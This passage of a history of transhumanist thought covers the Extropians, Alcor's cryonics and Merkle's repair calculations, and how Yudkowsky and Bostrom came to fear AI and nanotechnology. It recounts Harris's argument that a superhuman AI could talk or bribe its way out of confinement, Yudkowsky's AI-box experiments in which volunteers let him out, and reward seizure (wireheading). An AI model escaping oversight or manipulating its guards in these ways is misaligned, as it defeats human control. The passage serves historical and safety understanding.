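Regis attended the Extropians' first conference and wrote "Meet the Extropians" for *Wired* in October 1994. Hughes says the article made the group much better known. The next spring, McClellan's *The Tomorrow People* (1995), in The Observer, described the group to British readers as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. One member, Jay Prime Positive, discussed the body he would like after uploading. McClellan admired Hanson's plan for a market in ideas and remarked that "Down isn't an Extropian direction". That is close to true of the group's principles, but Hanson was among the members who most often told the others to calm down.

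Some of the symposium's contributors were more critical than the journalists. The novelist David Brin described the singularity as one of many hopes of transcendence through knowledge, along with Marxism, eugenics, cheap nuclear power and space colonies, and noted how often contempt for ordinary society accompanied them. He still thought a singularity likely, partly because he found the alternative too awful to accept, which is a reason to hope for one but not evidence that it will happen. Alexander Chislenko made a better technical point, that if programmers can model a small insect now, a million times more memory and speed will give them only "a lot of very fast insects" unless somebody also finds better ways to design minds.

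### Decline and closure

The institute's public events tended to focus on biology. An article that list members discussed in December 1999 described that year's conference as devoted to life extension and advances in genetic engineering, biochemistry and medicine. Extropy Institute's *Support our future* lists Minsky and Christine Peterson among the speakers at a later online summit, along with several specialists in ageing, genetics and medicine. Some of the discussion of AI had moved to SL4, a list that Yudkowsky ran. In January 2002 Clemmensen mentioned there that he had lost his 1996 paper, and Broderick, who had kept a copy, posted it.

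Technical problems eventually shut down the original Extropians' list. Members restarted it on another platform, where the discussion continued for years and became more political. The board closed the Extropy Institute in 2006, declaring its mission "essentially completed". More later ran Alcor.

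## Why did Alcor and the cryonics movement care about nanotechnology and AI?

Max More, who had led the Extropians, ran Alcor from 2010 to 2020. The two jobs had a lot in common because cryonics depends on future technology. No existing medicine can revive a person stored in liquid nitrogen, so Alcor's members were betting that later engineers would build machines small enough to repair cells and computers powerful enough to direct the repairs. They also needed civilisation to survive until then, and at least one member said so in print.

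### Tiny machines in a cryonics magazine

As water between the cells turns to ice, the remaining liquid becomes more concentrated and draws water out of the cells by osmosis. The cells shrink, and their membranes can break. Alcor's staff studied this damage in cats. In the July 1985 issue of Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics*, the editors wrote that they had spent about $25,000 on research in a year. They had frozen some cats under ideal conditions, and others after an hour without blood flow at body temperature and then a day in the cold, as often happened to human patients. The editors called the results preliminary, but said that cryonicists now had their first firm idea of how much structure survived.

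The same issue carried the third part of a series on mass-producing "sub-millimeter machines, devices, and replicating systems", so some cryonicists were reading about small self-copying machines a year before *Engines of Creation* came out. But a machine just under a millimetre long is dozens of times the width of a typical human cell. Drexler gave them a detailed account of machines small enough to work inside a cell.

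His book also brought in members. Jerry Lemler, a physician who had become Alcor's president, wrote in Alcor (2001) that the possibility of immortality first struck him when he read the book, "as though a hologram had popped out in front of my eyes". He added, half joking, that "post-Singularity authors" might write later editions of Alcor's handbook.

By the spring of 2004, nanotechnology dominated the news column in Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics* (2004). The column had items on molecular memory chips, a nanowire that detects disease and a strand of DNA that folds itself into an octahedron. Most of this was conventional research on small structures, very different from Drexler's assemblers. One item discussed the danger of people breathing in tiny particles, which has little to do with grey goo. AI got less attention. The column mentioned a forecast that robots would soon take many jobs, and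 when Alcor's chief executive listed the technologies he thought would vindicate cryonics, he named nanotechnology first and left AI out.

### Merkle's definition of death

Ralph Merkle made the fullest technical case for cryonics. He published a short version in the journal *Medical Hypotheses* in 1992 and the full argument in *Cryonics* in 1994. Kurzweil later praised Merkle's broadcast architecture for controlling replicators.

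Merkle pointed out that doctors change their criteria for death as medicine improves, and he looked for a definition that would never need to change. He proposed that a person is dead in the information-theoretic sense only when the brain structures that hold memory and personality are too disrupted for anyone to restore, even in principle. He compared the brain to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The machine stops working, but someone could still recover the pattern on its disk with enough effort. Burning the disk and stirring the ashes would destroy the pattern, just as cremation destroys the structures in a person's brain.

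This means a cryonicist only has to prove that the frozen brain contains enough traces for somebody to work out what it was like before. The brain doesn't have to work, or even be capable of recovering by itself.

Merkle gave several reasons to think it would. In animal experiments, neurons had recovered some function after as much as 60 per cent of the brain's liquid had turned to ice. Alcor was by then filling patients' blood vessels with glycerol, a kind of antifreeze, at a concentration that should keep ice below 40 per cent, provided the glycerol reached the tissue. He also cited a study of 143 cats whose brains went without blood for an hour at body temperature. Half regained major electrical activity, and one lived for a year with only minor damage.

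Merkle's argument about memory is less secure. One study put the capacity of human long-term memory at only a billion bits. The brain has perhaps 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, so there would be about a million synapses for each bit, and losing some of them might not matter. But Merkle also quoted an estimate of 10^13 bits for the cerebral cortex, which is ten thousand times larger and assumes that each synapse stores one bit. With so much less redundancy, damage to individual synapses could erase memories.

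### Taking a brain apart

Merkle then described how a repair might go. He did not expect anyone to use his method, since later engineers would surely find a better one. He chose it because it was simple enough to analyse. If even a crude method would work, he reasoned, cryonics is worth trying. The repair has three phases:

1. Machines break the frozen brain in half, then break the halves, and continue until the pieces are microscopic. Arms of eight sizes, from a metre down to 100 nanometres, pass the pieces along. Instruments record the type, position and orientation of every molecule.
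2. Computers use this record to work out what the healthy brain was like before the freezing and any earlier illness.
3. Machines rebuild the brain to that plan. Anyone who cares about keeping the same atoms can have the original molecules stored and put back.

To estimate how many machines this needs, he started from living cells. A ribosome takes about ten seconds to build a typical protein. Merkle allowed ten times as long to examine, repair and move one, and one second for each lipid, the much smaller molecule that makes up cell membranes. A brain contains about 1.2 × 10^21 proteins and 2 × 10^23 lipids, so the total work is:

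(1.2 × 10^21 × 100) + (2 × 10^23 × 1) = 3.2 × 10^23 machine-seconds

Spread over 10^8 seconds, or about three years, this requires 3.2 × 10^15 machines, which together would weigh between 5 and 53 grams. Even if he had underestimated the number ten-thousandfold, the machines would weigh about as much as a few people, and there would be room for them because they work outside the skull.

These figures show that the number of molecules is no obstacle if the machines exist, but they are weaker evidence that such machines can be built. Ribosomes work in warm liquid, while the first phase takes place in hard-frozen tissue, where no natural molecular machinery operates. Merkle relied on Drexler's designs for that phase.

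### Ten trillion analysts

The second phase needs a great deal of computing. Merkle allowed 10^15 joules of energy for it, or about ten megawatts for three years. He calculated that this would be enough for 10^37 elementary operations, based on Drexler's designs for mechanical computers and a cautious estimate of their energy use. He thought very cheap solar cells could supply the power for less than $10,000, most of it rent for desert land.

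Performing 10^37 operations over three years would take the raw computing power of about ten trillion human brains. Merkle explained that if the patient's brain were divided into cubes smaller than a typical cell, each cube could have the full attention of its own human analyst for those three years. To estimate the memory needed, he assumed 10^13 programs, each with the analytical skill of a person, though he thought specialised programs would probably need less.

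So cryonics depended on AI as well as nanotechnology. Merkle's budget covers the computing power but doesn't explain how the programs would work out what a damaged synapse looked like when it was healthy. Ten trillion programs with human-level skill would also have larger consequences than reviving the dead, and other people in this history were already asking whether anyone could control such programs.

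### The main scientific objection

Nobody has revived a human brain after cooling it to the temperature of liquid nitrogen, so nobody knows whether memories survive the process. Cryonicists reply that failure to revive someone today proves little, because the information may still be there for better tools to read. That is logically sound, but it also means cryonics cannot be proved wrong in anyone's lifetime. Merkle admitted that clinical trials could not settle the question in time to help the people who have to decide. He argued that a dying person has nothing to lose by trying. That is true of their health, but cryonics also costs money.

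Much depends on how quickly a team reaches the patient. Merkle thought the evidence supported, but did not prove, the claim that a brain keeps its information for at least a few hours after blood stops flowing. In March 2004 a member with stomach cancer died in his sleep near Los Angeles. His wife found him about two hours later and packed ice around his head. According to Alcor's published case report, the team reached him nearly five hours after his heart probably stopped, then drove him for seven hours to Arizona. Protective solution began to enter his brain almost sixteen hours after his death. The surgeons saw small blood clots, and his brain had shrunk unevenly. The solution still reached its target strength in the veins leaving the head, and cooling had slowed the decay. But Merkle's best evidence came from laboratory experiments on animals, which did not involve waiting for a team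 to arrive.

### A personal stake in survival

A patient also has to remain in storage until the technology exists, and then somebody has to want to use it. It would make sense for cryonicists to worry more than most people about the distant future, since they hope to live in it. If a patient must wait 150 years and each year has a 0.2 per cent chance of a disaster that ends the storage, the patient has about a 74 per cent chance of lasting that long. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance falls to about 22 per cent.

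The claim that this stake made members worry about extinction is mostly an inference. R. Michael Perry, a regular columnist in Alcor's magazine, comes closest to confirming it in his 2004 column "Can We Beat Doomsday?". He wrote that for revival to happen, "progress of the right sort must continue", then asked whether opponents of technology would win, or whether a war might destroy humanity and perhaps all other life.

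Perry built the column around two essays of the 1920s. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had imagined science saving civilisation through better crops and embryos grown outside the womb from selected parents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell answered that governments would use such powers against their rivals. Perry thought events had confirmed far more of Russell's pessimism than he would have liked. He wrote that neither man had imagined anything worse than the collapse of civilisation, but that modern weapons might cause human extinction. Writing less than three years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he feared small groups of suicidal terrorists more than governments, and he did not mention AI as a threat.

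His remedy was more life extension. He argued that mortal people's frustrations and hatreds would eventually destroy humanity unless individuals could look forward to a long future. He gave no evidence that people who expected to live for centuries would be less violent, and the conclusion conveniently supported his own cause, cryonics. His example shows that fear of extinction does not always make people want to slow technology down.

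Cryonics could equally have been a reason for patience. Merkle noted that because patients can wait for centuries, it hardly matters exactly when the repair technology arrives. Someone who trusts the storage can let engineers take an extra fifty years to make assemblers safe, while a healthy sixty-year-old who has made no cryonics arrangements would probably die before they finished. But a member who fears that the storage will fail has a reason to want the technology quickly.

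Members had grounds for that fear. A film producer who researched cryonics in 1985 told Alcor that he had found stories of bodies thawed and abandoned. In 1988 the authorities in Riverside, California, held six people from Alcor who refused to help them remove a patient, Dora Kent, from storage, but Alcor kept her. In 2004 Alcor fought off an Arizona bill that its chief executive said would have closed it down. At least in the short term, patients were more likely to be lost to a court order or bankruptcy than to a rogue machine.

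Patients would also need people in the future to be kind. By Merkle's figures, a little kindness would be enough, since the computing would cost less than a used car. But if machines controlled the resources, the low price would help only if they cared about frozen people at all.

### The same people again

Merkle joined Alcor's board, Robin Hanson signed up with Alcor to be preserved, and Alcor preserved Hal Finney in 2014. These ties made it easy for ideas to pass between cryonicists, Extropians and the Foresight Institute. They don't show that cryonics led anyone to worry about AI, because someone who already expected superhuman machines would have found cryonics more plausible for the same reasons.

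The movement was too small to have much influence through numbers alone. In early 2004 Alcor had 662 members who had arranged for their own preservation, 613 of them in the United States, and 64 patients in storage. The L5 Society once had several times as many members.

### Harris and the Krell machine

The magazine's most sustained warning about AI was *The Return of the Krell Machine*, by the physician Steven Harris (2001), which Alcor reprinted from *Skeptic* in the last quarter of 2001. It begins with the film *Forbidden Planet* (1956), in which an alien species, the Krell, builds an enormous machine that creates any object a person imagines. The Krell forget that the machine will also obey their unconscious hatreds, and it wipes them out in a night.

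Harris believed engineers were approaching something similar by two routes. Nanotechnology would eventually make almost any stable object on command, and the singularity would bring minds far better than ours, quite probably before 2050. He shared the common view that either would soon lead to the other, and he expected a superhuman AI to use molecular machines as its "muscle".

He did not expect guards to hold such an AI any better than chimpanzees could keep people in Alcatraz. An AI useful enough to be worth building would probably have enough contact with the world to win over some of its captors. It might also get rich and use the money to influence democracies' laws or bribe an outlaw government. Vinge had made a similar argument about confinement, but Harris added a better one about rules. People don't know how to write a mind superior to their own, so they will have to let it program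 itself by learning. They won't fully understand the result or be sure that any rule they gave it will last. Engineers now make AI systems largely by training them, and still have trouble explaining what the systems have learned.

Harris also worried about grey goo and engineered plagues, but he thought defensive nanomachines might stop those. He saw no such defence against nuclear weapons, which self-copying machines could make cheap by enriching uranium.

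The "Empty Planet Syndrome" in Harris's subtitle refers to films and novels in which an advanced species, such as the Krell, dies or departs and leaves its machines running. Harris explained that novelists write about what comes after a singularity because they can't write a convincing story set inside one. The empty planets are therefore poor evidence about what happens to real civilisations, and Harris doesn't argue that the galaxy is silent because civilisations destroy themselves.

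At the end of the essay, which depends less on fiction, Harris pointed out that computers connect easily to each other but not to brains. Machines may therefore outgrow all human intelligence before anyone can safely join a mind to them, and the machines will then decide whether people may follow. This challenges Kurzweil's hope that humans would merge with AI. Harris's main fear was that humanity would survive but be left behind, perhaps barred from using technology to try again. Patients in liquid nitrogen would be in the same position, with even less bargaining power.

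Harris was also uneasy about the enthusiasts. He wrote that cryonics, then nanotechnology and then the singularity had each served some believers as an end-times religion, and Alcor printed the remark. When he revised the essay in 2002, he added a note calling the website of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute "unabashedly boosterish".

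## How did Yudkowsky and Bostrom move from enthusiasm to fear of extinction?

In 2002, Harris called the Singularity Institute's website boosterish. Late that year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, decided that the AI he had once planned to build would have killed everyone. Nick Bostrom had published *Existential Risks* earlier in the year. Both men began as enthusiasts, and neither stopped hoping for the future that transhumanists wanted.

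Most of the evidence about Yudkowsky's change of mind comes from essays he wrote in 2008 to show how a clever person can go wrong. In one, he warned that he didn't fully trust his memory of his old arguments. But some of his messages to the Extropians' list and a long plan from 2000 survive, and they support the main outline of his account.

### Pournelle, Regis and Vinge

At nine, Yudkowsky read *A Step Farther Out*, the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's reply to the Club of Rome and others who predicted shortages and famine. He thus grew up with the same dispute over limits to growth that had produced the L5 Society. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls dividing the world into the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed vaccination and steam engines. He especially disliked anyone who said technology has risks as well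 as benefits, because he assumed they wanted either applause or regulation.

In 2008 he still thought this dislike had some basis. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping harmful drugs off the market, but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying useful ones. One reader objected that the estimate leaves out the quack remedies that nobody tries to sell because they would never be approved. The estimate is also a poor guide to technologies that could kill everyone. In medicine, researchers can compare the harm from too much caution with the harm from too little because people survive both mistakes and can count the victims.

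At eleven, Yudkowsky read *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* and began to dream of uploading himself, living in his favourite fictional worlds and exploring the galaxy. He then borrowed a collection of Vinge's stories from the library. In it, Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, "the world will pass beyond our understanding" (p. 47). In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled thinking that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

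A few months later he wrote *Staring into the Singularity*. Yudkowsky (1996), then seventeen, announced it to the Extropians on 18 November in *Sites*, with an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The announcement mentions no danger that would make speed necessary, so his hurry seems to have predated any sense of danger.

### Why he trusted a superintelligence

By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do. He reconstructs it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another of the 2008 essays:

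1. Life may have no meaning. In that case every outcome is equally good, so this possibility can't favour one choice over another, and people can ignore it when they decide what to do.
2. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is. Philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so the problem is probably too hard for humans.
3. A superintelligence could solve it, so people should build one.

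The first step is valid, given the assumption that every outcome is worth zero if life has no meaning. If *p* is the chance that life has no meaning, the expected value of an action is *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × its value if life has a meaning. The first term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect how actions compare.

Yudkowsky also argued that if a superintelligence wiped out humanity, either that was the right thing to do or nothing was right or wrong, in which case building it couldn't be wrong. This assumes that a mind that works out what is right will also do it. A machine whose only goal is park benches, to use Bostrom's example from the 1998 symposium, could understand human ethics perfectly and use that knowledge only to predict who would try to stop it. Yudkowsky later traced his mistake to this assumption, which he had never stated even to himself.

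In September 1998 Yudkowsky was still sure that superintelligences would be ethical, but he no longer thought this ruled out their "taking us apart for spare atoms" if efficiency required it. He asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die while giving birth to something greater. He also said his dedication would hardly change if the chances of the various outcomes moved anywhere between 0 and 90 per cent. He had accepted that AI might kill everyone, but he did not treat this as a reason to do anything differently until about four years later.

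### Diamond walls

Yudkowsky's first fear was of nanotechnology. He recalls joining a debate in 1997 or 1998 about whether it would favour attackers or defenders. Some fellow enthusiasts thought defence would be easy and talked of unassailable walls of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky answered that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. He also pointed out that people couldn't even secure computer networks, where they can observe and control every bit.

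By the end of the debate he had noticed for the first time that intelligent life on Earth might not survive. He told a reader in 2008 that he thought of engineered plagues only later, and that he had not thought nuclear weapons or military robots were likely to kill everyone.

He was right about the walls, but an advantage for attackers doesn't by itself lead to extinction. Nuclear missiles are also very hard to stop, yet the countries that have them have avoided nuclear war with each other, at least partly because they expect retaliation. Yudkowsky argued in 2000 that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make such a war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons lack them. Even so, as one reader of his 2008 essay remarked, if nanotechnology lets whoever strikes first win, you would expect the winners to survive.

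In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky writes that he realised he must have been too attached to the benefits to see the danger. But he did not re-examine the other conclusions he had reached in that frame of mind. He decided that people had to build AI as fast as possible so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He had already been planning to do this, "but now, with a different reason". There is good cause to suspect his reasoning, because the mortal danger he had discovered supported his existing plan.

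His fear of nanotechnology soon became extreme. In a January 1999 message, *Re: Major Technologies*, he told the Extropians that researchers at Foresight or at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, would naively release the information and someone would "reduce the Earth to grey goo". Another member, Billy Brown, assured him that Foresight's people had thought a good deal about how to avoid this.

### The case for building AI before nanotechnology

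People at Foresight Institute meetings had discussed since the 1989 conference whether AI or nanotechnology would come first, according to the institute's *Nanotech and AI*. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed to build a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person at first but able to redesign itself. He wanted to build it by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010, if not sooner. His best guess was 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading. For AI to arrive before nanotechnology, somebody had to bring it forward by ten years or more, which he considered plausible because AI was relatively easy to invest in and speed up. He thought uploading had no chance of arriving first.

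His forecast for a world that made no such effort "ends with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons". He expected powerful organisations to develop the weapons as fast as they could and use them for blackmail or attack, while other people tried to hack in or seize control. He now thought grey goo much less likely than war. He admitted that he found it hard to picture the stages of the collapse, which was a serious gap because his argument depended on the collapse being nearly certain. He also suggested survival stations in space, and a record of AI research that could outlast a nuclear war.

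Some simple algebra shows what the argument depends on. Let *a* be the chance that AI kills everyone if it comes first, and *n* the chance that nanotechnology does so if it comes first. Let *b* be the chance that AI kills everyone if it arrives second, after extra years of work on making it safe. Assume that a good AI would remove the danger from nanotechnology, perhaps by designing defences. The total risks are then:

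AI first: *a*

Nanotechnology first: *n* + (1 − *n*)*b*

The numbers in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| *n* | *a* | *b* | Risk with AI first | Risk with nanotechnology first | Safer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | AI first |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | Nanotechnology first |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.76 | AI first |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | AI first |

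If the extra years don't make AI safer, AI should come first, because humanity then runs one risk instead of two. But a modest improvement in safety can reverse this. With *n* at 0.1 and *a* at 0.5, waiting is safer if *b*, the risk from AI after the delay, is below about 0.44. If *n* is larger than *a*, developing AI first is always safer, however much people learn while they wait.

Yudkowsky's view in those years was close to the last row of the table, but with a much larger *n*. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls believing that if humanity survived until the singularity, nothing could go wrong with it. Someone who thinks *a* is practically zero would see any danger from nanotechnology as a reason to reach the singularity sooner.

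The argument also assumes that AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology. If it did not, and *a* equalled *b*, the order would make no difference. *a* also depends on how people build the AI, since a team racing to meet a 2005 deadline would have less time to find its mistakes.

One part of his plan does favour hurrying. If nanotechnology came first, he expected extremely powerful molecular computers to follow almost at once, and he wanted a crude AI ready by then, one that would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching far more possibilities. Other people could do the same with less care. Nanotechnology might therefore leave little time for safety work, and *b* could turn out higher than *a*.

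Nobody had built an assembler by 2010, and nobody has since. Rushing out a seed AI in 2005 would have exposed everyone to *a* in order to avoid a danger that didn't arrive.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky's plan called for a non-profit organisation to pay for the work. He guessed it would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. He was very reluctant to found it himself, because he wanted to write the AI and thought he had the wrong personality for running an organisation.

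In May 2000 Yudkowsky attended a gathering hosted by the Foresight Institute, nanotechnology's leading advocate, where Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel talked to him about starting an organisation. The three founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The new institute's plan named nanotechnology as the main threat.

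The institute's first stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Its founders wanted to build such a machine soon and were not asking anybody to slow down. They treated friendliness as a design requirement. In 2001 the institute launched a programming language called Flare to help with the work.

Yudkowsky explained the requirement in *Creating Friendly AI*, released in draft in April 2001 and in full that June. He argued that an AI would have no reason to rebel or seek revenge unless its makers gave it one, because those impulses are products of human evolution. But a machine designed to win its programmers' approval might seize control of whatever records the approval, a failure now known as wireheading. A step towards a goal might also replace the goal. For example, a machine told to raise money for a hospital might keep raising it after the hospital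 was finished. His main remedy was to have the AI treat its goals as a best guess at what its makers meant, so that it would want them to correct its mistakes. This is a good idea, but it works only if the AI already cares about what they meant, and programmers could get that wrong too.

Drexler praised the book for beginning to fill one of the largest gaps in the picture of humanity's future. Yudkowsky's thinking had changed since 1997, when he assumed that a superintelligence would find the right goals without help, but he had not yet changed his mind about speed.

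In 2002 Yudkowsky ran two experiments to test Vinge's claim that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up. He played the AI and tried to persuade a volunteer, over a text connection, to let him out. Timelines records that both volunteers, Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, released him. The sample was tiny, and the volunteers had nothing real to lose by giving in. But Yudkowsky succeeded without superhuman intelligence, which weakened the case for relying on a human guard.

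### The reversal of late 2002

Yudkowsky says that he re-examined his 1997 AI designs after he came to better understand optimisation, the way a mind steers the world towards some outcomes rather than others. He concluded that good outcomes are a very small fraction of the possible ones, and that his designs would not have achieved them. He had no working code and no prospect of any, but he refused to use this as an excuse, because he had intended to build and run an AI, which he compared to building a gun, loading it and shooting himself in the head.

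His other reasons concerned how he had been thinking. He had argued that his project was the best one available and that delay would let worse projects win. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he says these arguments might have been correct and still have got everyone killed, because a project can be better than its rivals without being safe. He also noticed that AI researchers readily imagine a rival beating them, but that six billion deaths caused by their own mistake don't seem real to them. He decided that he should not have gone ahead until he knew it was safe, and that he had to admit he was not ready to write code.

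In terms of the earlier calculation, he had raised his estimate of *a* from nearly zero to nearly one for any AI built without a proper theory of how to make it safe. With *a* that high, the danger from nanotechnology no longer justifies rushing unless *n* is just as high. His rule about safe ground is less convincing as a general principle, because standing still can also be dangerous, as he had argued for four years.

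Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments on the essay that anyone who tried to solve the safety problem without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss important things. He also expected safety to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a cautious group was unlikely to finish first. Another reader replied that there is no point in arriving first with a machine that destroys everything. The problem is so hard because both were right. Yudkowsky could avoid causing the disaster himself by stopping, but this did nothing to stop anyone else.

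Yudkowsky kept working towards AI. In December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see organisations try to raise human intelligence, starting with at least $100 million a year, but that people weren't paying enough attention to support this and computers kept getting faster. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003. Until 2007 its stated purpose was still to create a Friendly AI. That year it added supporting research on safe AI more widely, and in 2010 it added improving humanity's chance of surviving future technology.

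In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked Yudkowsky how he differed from Kurzweil. Yudkowsky said that outcomes "are not good by default" and that making them good would take hard work. He also described some conceivable worlds in which his institute's efforts would be unnecessary. In one, every sufficiently advanced AI is nice because moral truths motivate any mind that understands them. In 1997, he had believed that he lived in that world.

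### Bostrom's route

Bostrom's change was more gradual, and nobody has identified a moment when it happened. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) describes how Bostrom, as a teenager in Sweden in 1989, took a library book of German philosophy to a forest clearing and came away determined to spend his life studying. Bostrom left school to learn at home, took degrees in subjects including philosophy and physics, and found the Extropians in the mid-1990s. He often corresponded with Yudkowsky, whom he knew from the Extropians' mailing list.

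Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In an early declaration, the association called for systematic research into coming technologies and their long-term consequences. More than fifty people helped Bostrom with its *Transhumanist FAQ*, and the 2003 edition says plainly that these technologies could cause human extinction. Bostrom's association considered studying such dangers part of its work, while the Extropians had made optimism one of their principles.

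Bostrom's early writing on AI was still mostly about when it would surpass people. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he argued that this would probably happen within the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated the brain's computing power at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, and expected the best computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Like Moravec, he supported his claims about hardware better than his claims about software.

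### "Existential Risks"

By 2001 Bostrom was working on a list of ways humanity's future could end. In *Existential Risks*, published in 2002 in the journal that had grown out of the association, he defined existential risk to include permanent, drastic losses of potential as well as extinction. He sorted the risks into four classes, with names that allude to T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper.

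| Class | What happens | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | A sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, wipes out intelligent life | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology |
| Crunch | People survive but can never develop into something greater | Exhaustion of resources |
| Shriek | A posthuman future arrives, but only a narrow and undesirable version of it | A flawed superintelligence takes over |
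| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses everything people value | Evolution favours beings that don't care about those things |

Only the bangs require extinction or something close to it. A crunch might leave billions of people living ordinary lives forever, and Bostrom counted that as a catastrophe because he thought humanity could become much more. A reader who doesn't share the transhumanist hope may accept his list of bangs but not see some of the crunches as disasters.

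Bostrom ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction, which he called "bangs", by how likely he thought they were, and said the order was meant mainly to start a discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, below the possibility that we live in a simulation and somebody shuts it down. Accidental grey goo was sixth. He wrote that it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent. Nobody had statistics on these risks, so the ranking is useful mainly as a record of what an informed transhumanist feared in 2002.

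Bostrom treated these risks separately because people normally manage danger by trial and error, which doesn't work when they can't recover from the first error. Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion that year by thinking about the consequences his own mistake would have had.

Bostrom's main proposal was differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He doubted that anyone could stop a technology for good, but thought people could change the order in which technologies arrive. For example, a government might fund vaccines and disease monitoring before funding research that makes viruses easier to build.

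Like Yudkowsky in 2000, Bostrom thought superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. In a passage that *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes, he wrote that people must face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what". If it came first, it could shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences against them, whereas he wrote that nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. That may well be true of the technology itself, but it overlooks the years before superintelligence arrived, when researchers could learn how to make AI safe. As the table shows, their research wouldn't have to achieve much to change which technology should come first.

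### Why the same books led others elsewhere

Yudkowsky had to give up the belief that great intelligence brings goodness with it, which Bostrom doesn't seem to have held. By 1998 Bostrom already thought that a superintelligence could have any goal, so he only had to become more worried that somebody would give it a bad one. His doctoral research also gave him reason to think about extinction. It covered the doomsday argument, which uses probability theory to suggest that humanity may end sooner than people expect. Both men remained transhumanists. Ough reports that Bostrom's institute at Oxford worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement in its first years.

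Robin Hanson knew *Engines of Creation* and spent years on the same mailing list as Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but he didn't share their alarm, because he expected machine intelligence to spread through the whole economy, with many owners and designs. If he's right, no single project's mistake can doom everyone, and people can correct errors as they go. He did expect conflict between people and machines, but he saw it as an extreme case of the conflict between generations, which gets worse when change speeds up and parents find their children's values stranger.

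Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed about how fast an AI could improve itself, and their 2008 blog debate became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In his interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky defended the idea of an intelligence explosion by pointing out that humans didn't need exponentially larger brains than chimpanzees to become far more capable, and that chess programs didn't run into diminishing returns when they passed human players.

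Brains show that small changes in design can produce large gains in ability. But evolution made those changes over millions of years, so they don't show how quickly a mind could find the next change for itself. Chess programs improved because people kept working on them, so they don't show this either. Hanson could accept both examples and still expect the slower, more widely shared growth that made him less afraid.

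## What happened to the worry about molecular manufacturing?

Worry about molecular manufacturing reached its largest audience in April 2000, when *Wired* printed an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first in Bostrom's 2002 list of ways humanity might suddenly die out. In 2020 his Oxford colleague Toby Ord published a table of such risks that did not list nanotechnology separately.

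### Joy's case for giving up knowledge

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he heard Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle argue in a hotel bar about whether people would merge with robots. Joy had always thought of such talk as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, who gave him part of the then-unpublished *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that disturbed him most was by Ted Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski expected either that people would depend on machines until switching them off "would amount to suicide", or that a small elite would control the machines and have no use for anyone else. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

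*Engines of Creation* had made Joy feel calm about nanotechnology in the 1980s, because abundance seemed to be on its way whatever he did. Then physicists persuaded him that the technology might not work, or not any time soon. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules were now practical. Joy concluded that computers could be a million times more powerful by 2030, and that assemblers were quite likely within twenty years. He reread Drexler's book and was dismayed at how little he had remembered of its long section on dangers.

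Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines could all copy themselves, and that building them took knowledge more than rare materials or large plants. A few people could therefore do damage that had once required a state. He rejected Drexler's active shields, a kind of immune system for the planet, because they might attack the living things they were meant to protect. He thought the only realistic choice left was relinquishment, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

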